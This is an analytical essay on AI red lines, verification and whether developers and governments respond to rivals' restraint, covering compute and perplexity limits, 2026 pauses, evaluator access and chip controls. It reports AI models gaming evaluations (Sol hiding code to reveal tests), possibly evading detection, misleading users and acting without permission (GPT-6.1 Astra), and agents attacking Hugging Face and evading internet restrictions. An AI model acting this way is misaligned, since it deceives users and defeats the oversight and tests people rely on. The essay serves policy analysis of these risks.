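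Liu Chong, who directs a technology and strategy centre at a Chinese institute with ties to the state security ministry, doubts that fixed lines can work. In late September 2026 he argued that AI was changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, according to 최 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. He proposed a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. The United States and China would first agree on common terms, such as how much autonomy makes an AI system dangerous, what behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training.

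Liu's system would be easier to update than a treaty with a fixed number, and a disagreement about a low level of risk need not become a crisis. But it would still need boundaries between the levels, and the point at which developers must stop training is a red line, even if the two governments can move it. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. Disclosure would help outsiders judge the risk, but it would also give Chinese competitors more information about those models.

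### What a rival can see

Even an exact line will not deter a state that expects to cross it unseen. Jason Ross Arnold's critique of MAIM for AI Frontiers describes two mistakes a government could make. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead. American spies might also fail to notice that a Chinese developer had adopted a powerful new model design.

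Arnold thinks MAIM's supporters rely too much on computing power, chips and data centres, which are relatively easy to see. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had developed it with much less infrastructure than American frontier models required.

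A breakthrough could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to understand it before they had to act. They would have to follow many companies, some with several sites. Arnold thinks Chinese developers are harder to infiltrate than American ones because of their close ties to the state, although their openly released models reveal a good deal.

A spy sent to check a rival's progress could also steal its methods, and the rival could plant false information to appear less advanced. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI tools could eventually help with verification. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after a state has passed the point where others needed to stop it.

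R1 is weaker support for this argument than it first appears. DeepSeek released the model publicly, and no Chinese model has yet taken first place on Epoch AI's index. American officials missed a company that was catching up cheaply, but a company trying to pull far ahead might need many more chips, which would be harder to hide.

Arnold's worry about false alarms is harder to answer. Suppose that 2% of AI projects cross a red line, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of the projects that cross it but wrongly flag 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 that had crossed the line and 49 that hadn't. Nearly three quarters of their warnings would be false, even though they had classified about 95% of the projects correctly. A government would need to investigate further before it attacked anyone, and in a fast-moving crisis it might not have time.

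### Where to draw the line

Governments could reduce these errors by choosing a line that is easier to monitor. The table compares five possibilities.

| Line | What outsiders can see | How closely it tracks danger | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A lot if they can inspect chips, otherwise only rough signs | Loosely, because methods improve | Find more efficient methods |
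| Benchmark scores | Scores of released models, but not of secret ones | Well for some skills and poorly for others | Make the model look weaker |
| Automated AI research | Very little | Closely, if it leads to rapid self-improvement | Keep a few people involved |
| Incidents | Some of the damage, after it happens | Closely, but late | Hide what happened |
| Uses | Public products, but few military systems | Directly for that use, but not for others | Change the use later or in secret |

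Compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest of these to verify because training a frontier model takes so many chips. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would look for these chips using supply chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. It would allow no more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, at any site that inspectors didn't monitor. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the amount of compute the treaty bans, but only a week to reach the amount that requires approval. Inspectors could therefore enforce the ban much more easily than the approval rule.

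Progress in algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed compute limit. If developers became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10²⁴ today, which is more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. To keep the limit effective, the draft treaty would also restrict some research and check compliance through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. These research restrictions are much less exact than the compute limit.

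Automated AI research may be closer to the danger that MAIM is meant to prevent, but outsiders would struggle to see it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A rival can learn from such public statements what a company hopes to do, but not how much of its research AI already does. Even Anthropic, which can inspect all its own work, found its threshold for automated research difficult to apply.

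Incidents leave more evidence because the victim may notice them. Triolo suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could require a warning to the other. This trigger is well suited to prompting a phone call, but poorly suited to preventing dangerous research because it comes only after a system has escaped control. Triolo also thought the planned channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

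A limit on use still lets a country build the capability. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, for example, would let either country build a system that can act alone, as long as a person took part in the decision. A government would then have to trust its rival not to remove that person during a war.

### Two models and two hypothetical lines

The choice of scoring rule or test software can move a model's benchmark score across a threshold. This happened with two OpenAI models in 2026.

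Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. But Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. For example, it hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests it had to pass.

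Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports three estimates of Sol's time horizon, which differ by how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. It was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes.

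If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would fall well below the line under the usual rule and far above it if cheating counted as success. The middle estimate is above the line, but its interval includes values on both sides. METR considered none of the figures robust. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. The test would therefore have been poorly suited to a 50-hour line even if Sol had not cheated.

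Neither way of counting is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may be able to. Finding faults in test software is also a skill that is useful in a cyberattack. OpenAI could reasonably cite the 11.3-hour figure while a rival government worried about the 270-hour figure.

METR could still make the broader judgement that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. But a rival would accept that judgement only if it trusted METR, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the summary METR published. METR also warned that a model that misbehaved much less might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to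 AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

A model's test score can also depend on the software used with it, even when there is no suggestion of cheating, as happened with GPT-6 Astra in September. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave the model 62.7% on its reasoning test with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9% with other software, which included OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. It would therefore have crossed a red line set at 80% with the other software but not with the standard software.

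The standard score is fairer for comparing Astra with other developers' models. The higher score may be more relevant to danger, since it shows what the same model can do with the better support of OpenAI's features. A treaty could count the highest score that any approved software achieved. But better software written months after a model's release might then push it over the line without any change to the model itself.

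A penalty would also give a developer close to a legal limit good reason to prefer a low test score, whereas developers now compete for high ones.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

The limits that Pachocki and OpenAI proposed in November would rely partly on perplexity, which requires no tasks. A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Evaluators then look at the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually followed. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity *L* is:

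*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is e raised to the power *L*, the log-perplexity, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

OpenAI calculated its scores on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table shows each score as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

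| Log-perplexity | Average probability | What OpenAI says it saw |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known, but it expects new abilities |

These small differences in score separate very different models, so a limit would require precise measurement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's view that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. A perplexity limit could stop developers before they reached a danger nobody had thought to test for, but it would be hard to show in advance that the limit was in the right place.

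Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki admitted. Developers test on different text and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't measure any task that people care about, and it misses improvements made after pretraining, such as better reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that score, small improvements would correspond to larger leaps in ability.

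Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 20 for each. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Evaluators can fix this by dividing by characters instead of tokens, which gives both models 0.2. But they would also need a text that no developer had trained on, and rivals are unlikely to accept OpenAI's private code as the test.

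A more serious problem is that perplexity misses some improvements. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have allowed much of the progress that followed. He also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that OpenAI's method of measuring the scores may have affected the shape of its graph.

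Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusting for how each splits text into tokens. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore have slowed progress by about half, with a 95% confidence interval from a quarter to nearly two thirds.

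Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which partly addresses the objection that OpenAI measured only code. He is unsure whether the finding applies to closed models. It could also overstate the effect of a cap, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

Developers might also find ways to worsen a model's score without making it less capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could otherwise be extremely capable. Evaluators would notice this, but they might miss a subtler trick.

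In its post of 30 November, OpenAI accepted that interpreting shared standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Pachocki's proposal would tell developers exactly when to stop. However, it leaves open who would verify that they had made enough progress on safety to pass the limit, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

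### What would settle the dispute

A workable red line needs a measure that rivals accept, that outsiders can check and that developers cannot easily get around. Compute is the easiest measure for outsiders to check if governments allow inspections, but developers can get around a compute limit by improving their methods. Perplexity captures some of those improvements, but outsiders cannot check it without access to the model.

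Researchers could test whether perplexity deserves more trust. Several developers could let an independent evaluator score their models on secret text, then compare the scores with what the models can do. Another team could try to build a highly capable model with a deliberately poor score. If the scores matched ability across companies and the team failed to build such a model, critics would have much less reason to object to a perplexity limit. If the team succeeded cheaply, the limit would be unsafe to use on its own.

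Governments could combine several measures, but they would still have to choose between missing more crossings and raising more false alarms. Suppose three independent tests each miss 30% of crossings and give a false alarm 10% of the time. If one alarm is enough to declare a crossing, together they miss fewer than 3% of crossings but give a false alarm 27% of the time. If all three must agree, false alarms fall to 0.1%, but the tests miss about 66% of crossings.

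A graded system like Liu's could use both rules. One alarm might lead to an inspection, while sanctions or a halt would require all three. The combined tests would be less reliable if a developer could cheat on all of them in the same way, so at least one should measure something outside the developer's control, such as the electricity its data centres use.

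## Whether developers change course when rivals signal

Even an agreed measure would do little to slow AI development if developers ignored one another's restraint. A signal works only if it causes a rival to make the intended change. This is hard to show because developers who receive a signal are usually under other pressures too, and might have made the change anyway.

### An experiment with a simulated race

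An experiment can remove most of those other pressures. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game about developing AI. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

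A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback. This personal risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely at the higher maximum and expected risk attitudes to predict choices.

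The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high (a coefficient of 0.61 or 0.64), depending on whether the analysis accounted for the player's own first choice. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe move would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. The same figures suggest that players were also more likely to choose Safe if their opponent had just done so.

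The effect of falling behind was less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not statistically significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is therefore fairly weak.

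Looking for new patterns after predictions fail raises the risk of finding some by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect of the opponent's move (p = 0.002 or lower), but the players' shared history could explain it. A player's early Unsafe choices might have provoked the opponent to choose Unsafe too, and the player might have kept choosing Unsafe anyway. Analyzing the second round alone would give a cleaner test, because the opponent's first move cannot be a reaction to the player's choices.

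The experiment is also a limited guide to how companies behave. The players risked only their own winnings and could react to a rival's move in the next round. An AI developer can harm people who had no part in its decisions, answers to investors and employees, and can hide a training run for months. The players made moves but no announcements, so the game offers no evidence on whether developers believe one another's announcements. At most, the results make it plausible that a developer would respond to a rival's restraint if it could see it.

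Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start Safe and then respond to the opponent's last move. At 60% it was to start Unsafe and then respond, and at 10% it was always to choose Unsafe. Conditional restraint of the kind in Anthropic's policy therefore did best only when players faced a high risk of losing out through their own unsafe choices. These results assume that players reliably move towards higher-earning strategies. The version that best fitted the participants' behaviour had much more randomness and a greater mix of strategies.

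### How safety frameworks spread

After Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, 11 other companies published their own. Most did so after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies promised governments that they would publish such policies, so the spread of these frameworks is not clear evidence that developers copy a rival's caution.

The timing is consistent with government pressure, but imitation may also have contributed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that when one company makes a specific commitment, others find it harder to call that commitment impractical. Anthropic's policy may have influenced its rivals partly by giving governments an example to cite.

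Companies seem to have copied the idea of a framework more than its contents. If they had mainly been trying to match Anthropic, their policies should resemble Anthropic's fairly closely, but Stelling and colleagues found large differences when they scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a developer may be more or less careful in practice.

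Dario Amodei believes that competition for staff spreads good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Stelling and colleagues cite research that supports part of this account, which found that companies often respond to public assessments when their reputation affects hiring.

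But Amodei gives no examples, and his claim supports Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that people who want to work at Anthropic have reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety work.

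Developers could also have adopted frameworks because they all worried about the same dangers. No public evidence clearly distinguishes this explanation from imitation or government pressure. A company that keeps its framework today may also simply be obeying the law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. A framework can also help developers show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

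### Pauses after a developer's own accidents

Developers took more costly steps in 2026 than publishing policies. The table lists the main ones from August onwards.

| Date | Step | Developer's stated reason | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Attack on Hugging Face and Astra's cyber abilities | Completed |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work after an agent evaded internet restrictions | Carried out |
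| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Carried out, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| 15 October | Anthropic gives evaluators from METR employee-like access | Public accountability | Under way, with a first report published |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four evaluators | A clearer public view of risks | Agreed, with less access than Altman promised |
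| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | A higher standard of safety | Under way |

Rivals can take similar steps close together without influencing each other. On 7 April, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking abilities. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. OpenAI had also introduced a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI could hardly have developed a product and a release plan in two days, so the two companies had probably faced the same problem at about the same time.

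OpenAI's August pause followed an accident involving its own agents. After they attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had safer arrangements. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

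OpenAI cited both the attack and Astra's possible "Critical" cyber abilities as reasons for slowing the model's release. These were separate problems, since OpenAI had said that Astra played no part in the attack. It did not mention any rival's restraint. Its own safety framework also required it to slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

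Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The announcement came after OpenAI's, but Anthropic had also had similar, less severe incidents. Anthropic may have been imitating OpenAI or acting independently out of caution, and the order of events fits both explanations about equally well. A July letter from AI company employees may also have pressured both companies, though OpenAI didn't mention it in its August post.

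OpenAI's two decisions to hold back in September came soon after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. They were broadly the kind of restraint he wanted, but OpenAI had taken similar steps before his essay, and each decision had a specific cause inside the company. OpenAI paused training after an agent got around internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. The other decision concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Mowshowitz. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

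OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since customers are unlikely to want one that misleads them. Altman treated the decision as a normal part of business. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

If a developer pauses after its own accident, the pause is weak evidence that a rival's signal worked. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer that has just had an accident pauses 80% of the time if rivals' signals have no effect and 90% of the time if they have one. Someone who began with even odds that signals matter should raise that estimate only to about 53% after seeing a pause. A pause without a recent accident would be much more informative. If a developer in that position pauses 5% of the time when signals have no effect and 20% of the time when they have one, a pause should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

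### What followed Amodei's September essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down: the growing use of AI to build new AI, and OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. OpenAI did not mean the accident to influence anyone, so it was not a signal, but it may have affected Anthropic more than anything OpenAI said.

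Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for his proposal. Elon Musk of xAI thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. OpenAI's Altman said the company had already been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If so, the essay may have led him to speak publicly about a change OpenAI was already considering.

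Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies' statements about the essay are a poor guide to whether it affected them, because a developer can reject a call to slow down and still delay a product, or endorse the call without changing its research.

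### Whether OpenAI matched Anthropic's evaluators

Altman's promise about evaluators is easier to check. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too.

Anthropic began to carry out its commitment about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic described their access as broadly comparable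 to that of its own risk assessment teams.

The first results were published on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and explain that their basis was partly secret. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

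CNA had reported that METR could publish without approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR said that for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements. Either way, a rival reading the report could check only part of the reasoning, even though METR's staff were working inside Anthropic.

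OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it can publicly explain the limits of its work.

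The four organisations evaluating OpenAI have considerably limited access to its employees and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

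OpenAI therefore did part of what Altman promised. Outside evaluators have agreements and some deep access, but not the "employee-like" access he pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the pledge. Anthropic's example may have influenced what Altman said in September more than what OpenAI set up in November.

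OpenAI might have started a similar programme without Anthropic. It had worked with outside evaluators for years, and on 18 August, before Amodei's essay, it said it intended "to involve external organizations" in its new safety work. In late September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI linked its November programme to that accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

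ITPro treats the reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI said only that the evaluations "also support" its commitments under the accord. But the company was clearly under pressure. California sued it around the same time, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Amodei's essay best explains why Altman promised employee-like access when he did. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have had no outside evaluators without the essay.

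### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The delay did not clearly follow an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision.

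OpenAI had paused training about two months earlier, so Anthropic's delay is the closest case so far of one developer slowing down after another did, without an accident of its own as the immediate reason. The delay is also the relevant kind of change because Anthropic held back training rather than only a product. But the statement StanislavKrym quotes does not list OpenAI's restraint as a reason or include the date of Anthropic's decision.

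Anthropic had other reasons to wait. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also had incidents earlier in the year, and its higher standard could be a late response to those. Amodei presented the delay as a first step towards the rules he wanted Congress to adopt, so he may have been trying more to influence lawmakers than to respond to a rival.

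OpenAI's pauses may also have affected Anthropic without changing what it believed about OpenAI's intentions. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could hold back because it had a clear lead. When a rival pauses, a developer loses less ground by waiting, even if nobody sees the pause as an invitation to slow down.

Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic should not release another top model until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another developer caught up. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had not publicly asked Anthropic to wait, and another rival might have caught up by then, so Anthropic did not break any understanding. Still, the release is evidence that OpenAI's restraint in September did not lead Anthropic to hold back its products.

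The delay could still be a costly signal to others, in the form of a sunk cost. Six weeks is nearly as long as a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares, listed on 19 November, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but if investors welcomed the delay, it hurt Anthropic less than the lost time suggests. Some sceptics had dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of the share sale, Alberto wrote. That motive fits the November announcement less well because the sale was over, though Anthropic still benefits from a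 higher share price.

The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The delay is unlikely to stop all this progress, since other research can continue. Even if it did so for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at its earlier speed.

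### Evidence that could separate the causes

Developers' public explanations may never show whether they respond to one another, since a company that said it had slowed because a competitor did might seem to admit to an illegal agreement. Mowshowitz cited legal concerns as his reason for not asking Anthropic to announce the restraint he proposed. If a developer doesn't mention its rivals, that is therefore only weak evidence that it ignored them.

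Dated internal plans would be more useful. If a developer had scheduled a training run, learned that a rival had slowed, and then postponed the run with no accident or new legal duty to explain the delay, the rival's restraint would be a likely cause. Records of the decision could show whether managers had discussed that restraint. METR has people working at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it may be well placed to make this comparison, if its access covers such records and both companies let it publish the result.

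If OpenAI, Google or xAI postpones training during Anthropic's delay, and has had no recent accident, that would be better evidence that developers respond to rivals than any of the 2026 pauses. The evidence would be stronger still if the company resumed when Anthropic did, since a developer responding only to its own safety problems would have no reason to follow a rival's timetable. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If a competitor releases a much better model first, Anthropic's decision will show whether it is willing to keep waiting while rivals continue.

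## Whether governments change course when rivals signal

Governments can back their signals with licences and sanctions, so foreign developers have more reason to heed them than a competitor's signals. Judging whether a signal worked still requires knowing what the government announced, what the other side did next, and whether it would have done the same without the signal.

Government measures can change a rival's behavior without changing its goals. A developer that trains a smaller model because it can't get chips has not agreed to hold back, and it would probably return to its original plan if chips became available again.

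### Chip controls and Chinese ambitions

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Federal Reserve's estimate of the two countries' shares of high-end AI compute, cited by Just Security, was 74% and 14% in October 2025.

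Export controls explain only part of this difference. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese developers were short of money as well as chips. In May 2026 OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese developers were worth about $20 billion each. Even without controls, they could not have bought as many chips as their American rivals.

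China has not filled the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese production. It estimated that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026, and that a modest expansion of Huawei's AI chip production would need at most 20,000 of them. But this estimate covers only dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. A finished AI chip also needs fast memory, so China could have plenty of dies and still be short of chips.

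Smuggling offers better evidence about intentions, because the controls clearly forbid it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total AI compute.

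Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It collected public allegations of diverted chips, discounted the weaker ones and scaled up the total to allow for undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many each sold. The two methods gave fairly close medians of 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about how much diversion investigators and journalists missed. Epoch AI thought they might have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of it.

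In the same estimate, smuggling roughly tripled from the equivalent of 159,000 H100s in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over the next three months. The tighter rule seems to have encouraged some buyers to break the law, though demand for AI chips was also growing quickly everywhere.

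Chinese developers also adapted legally. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, another chip that Nvidia made to comply with the controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article that argued controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently. This claim is hard to test because efficiency also saves money, so DeepSeek might have pursued it even with unlimited chips.

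The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much the controls achieved, because we don't know how large it would have been without them. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. Both figures can be right, since a small difference in score can take months to close.

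The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres seems to be limiting supply in the same way. Z.AI designed its delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, The Business Times reported. Z.AI apparently still plans to finish it.

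The rule may have done more to change the plans of intermediary companies. According to headlines in The Business Times, Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and Malaysia plans to alert its data centres about firms on the American blacklist. These operators face a specific penalty and can sell their capacity to someone else, an alternative Moonshot doesn't have.

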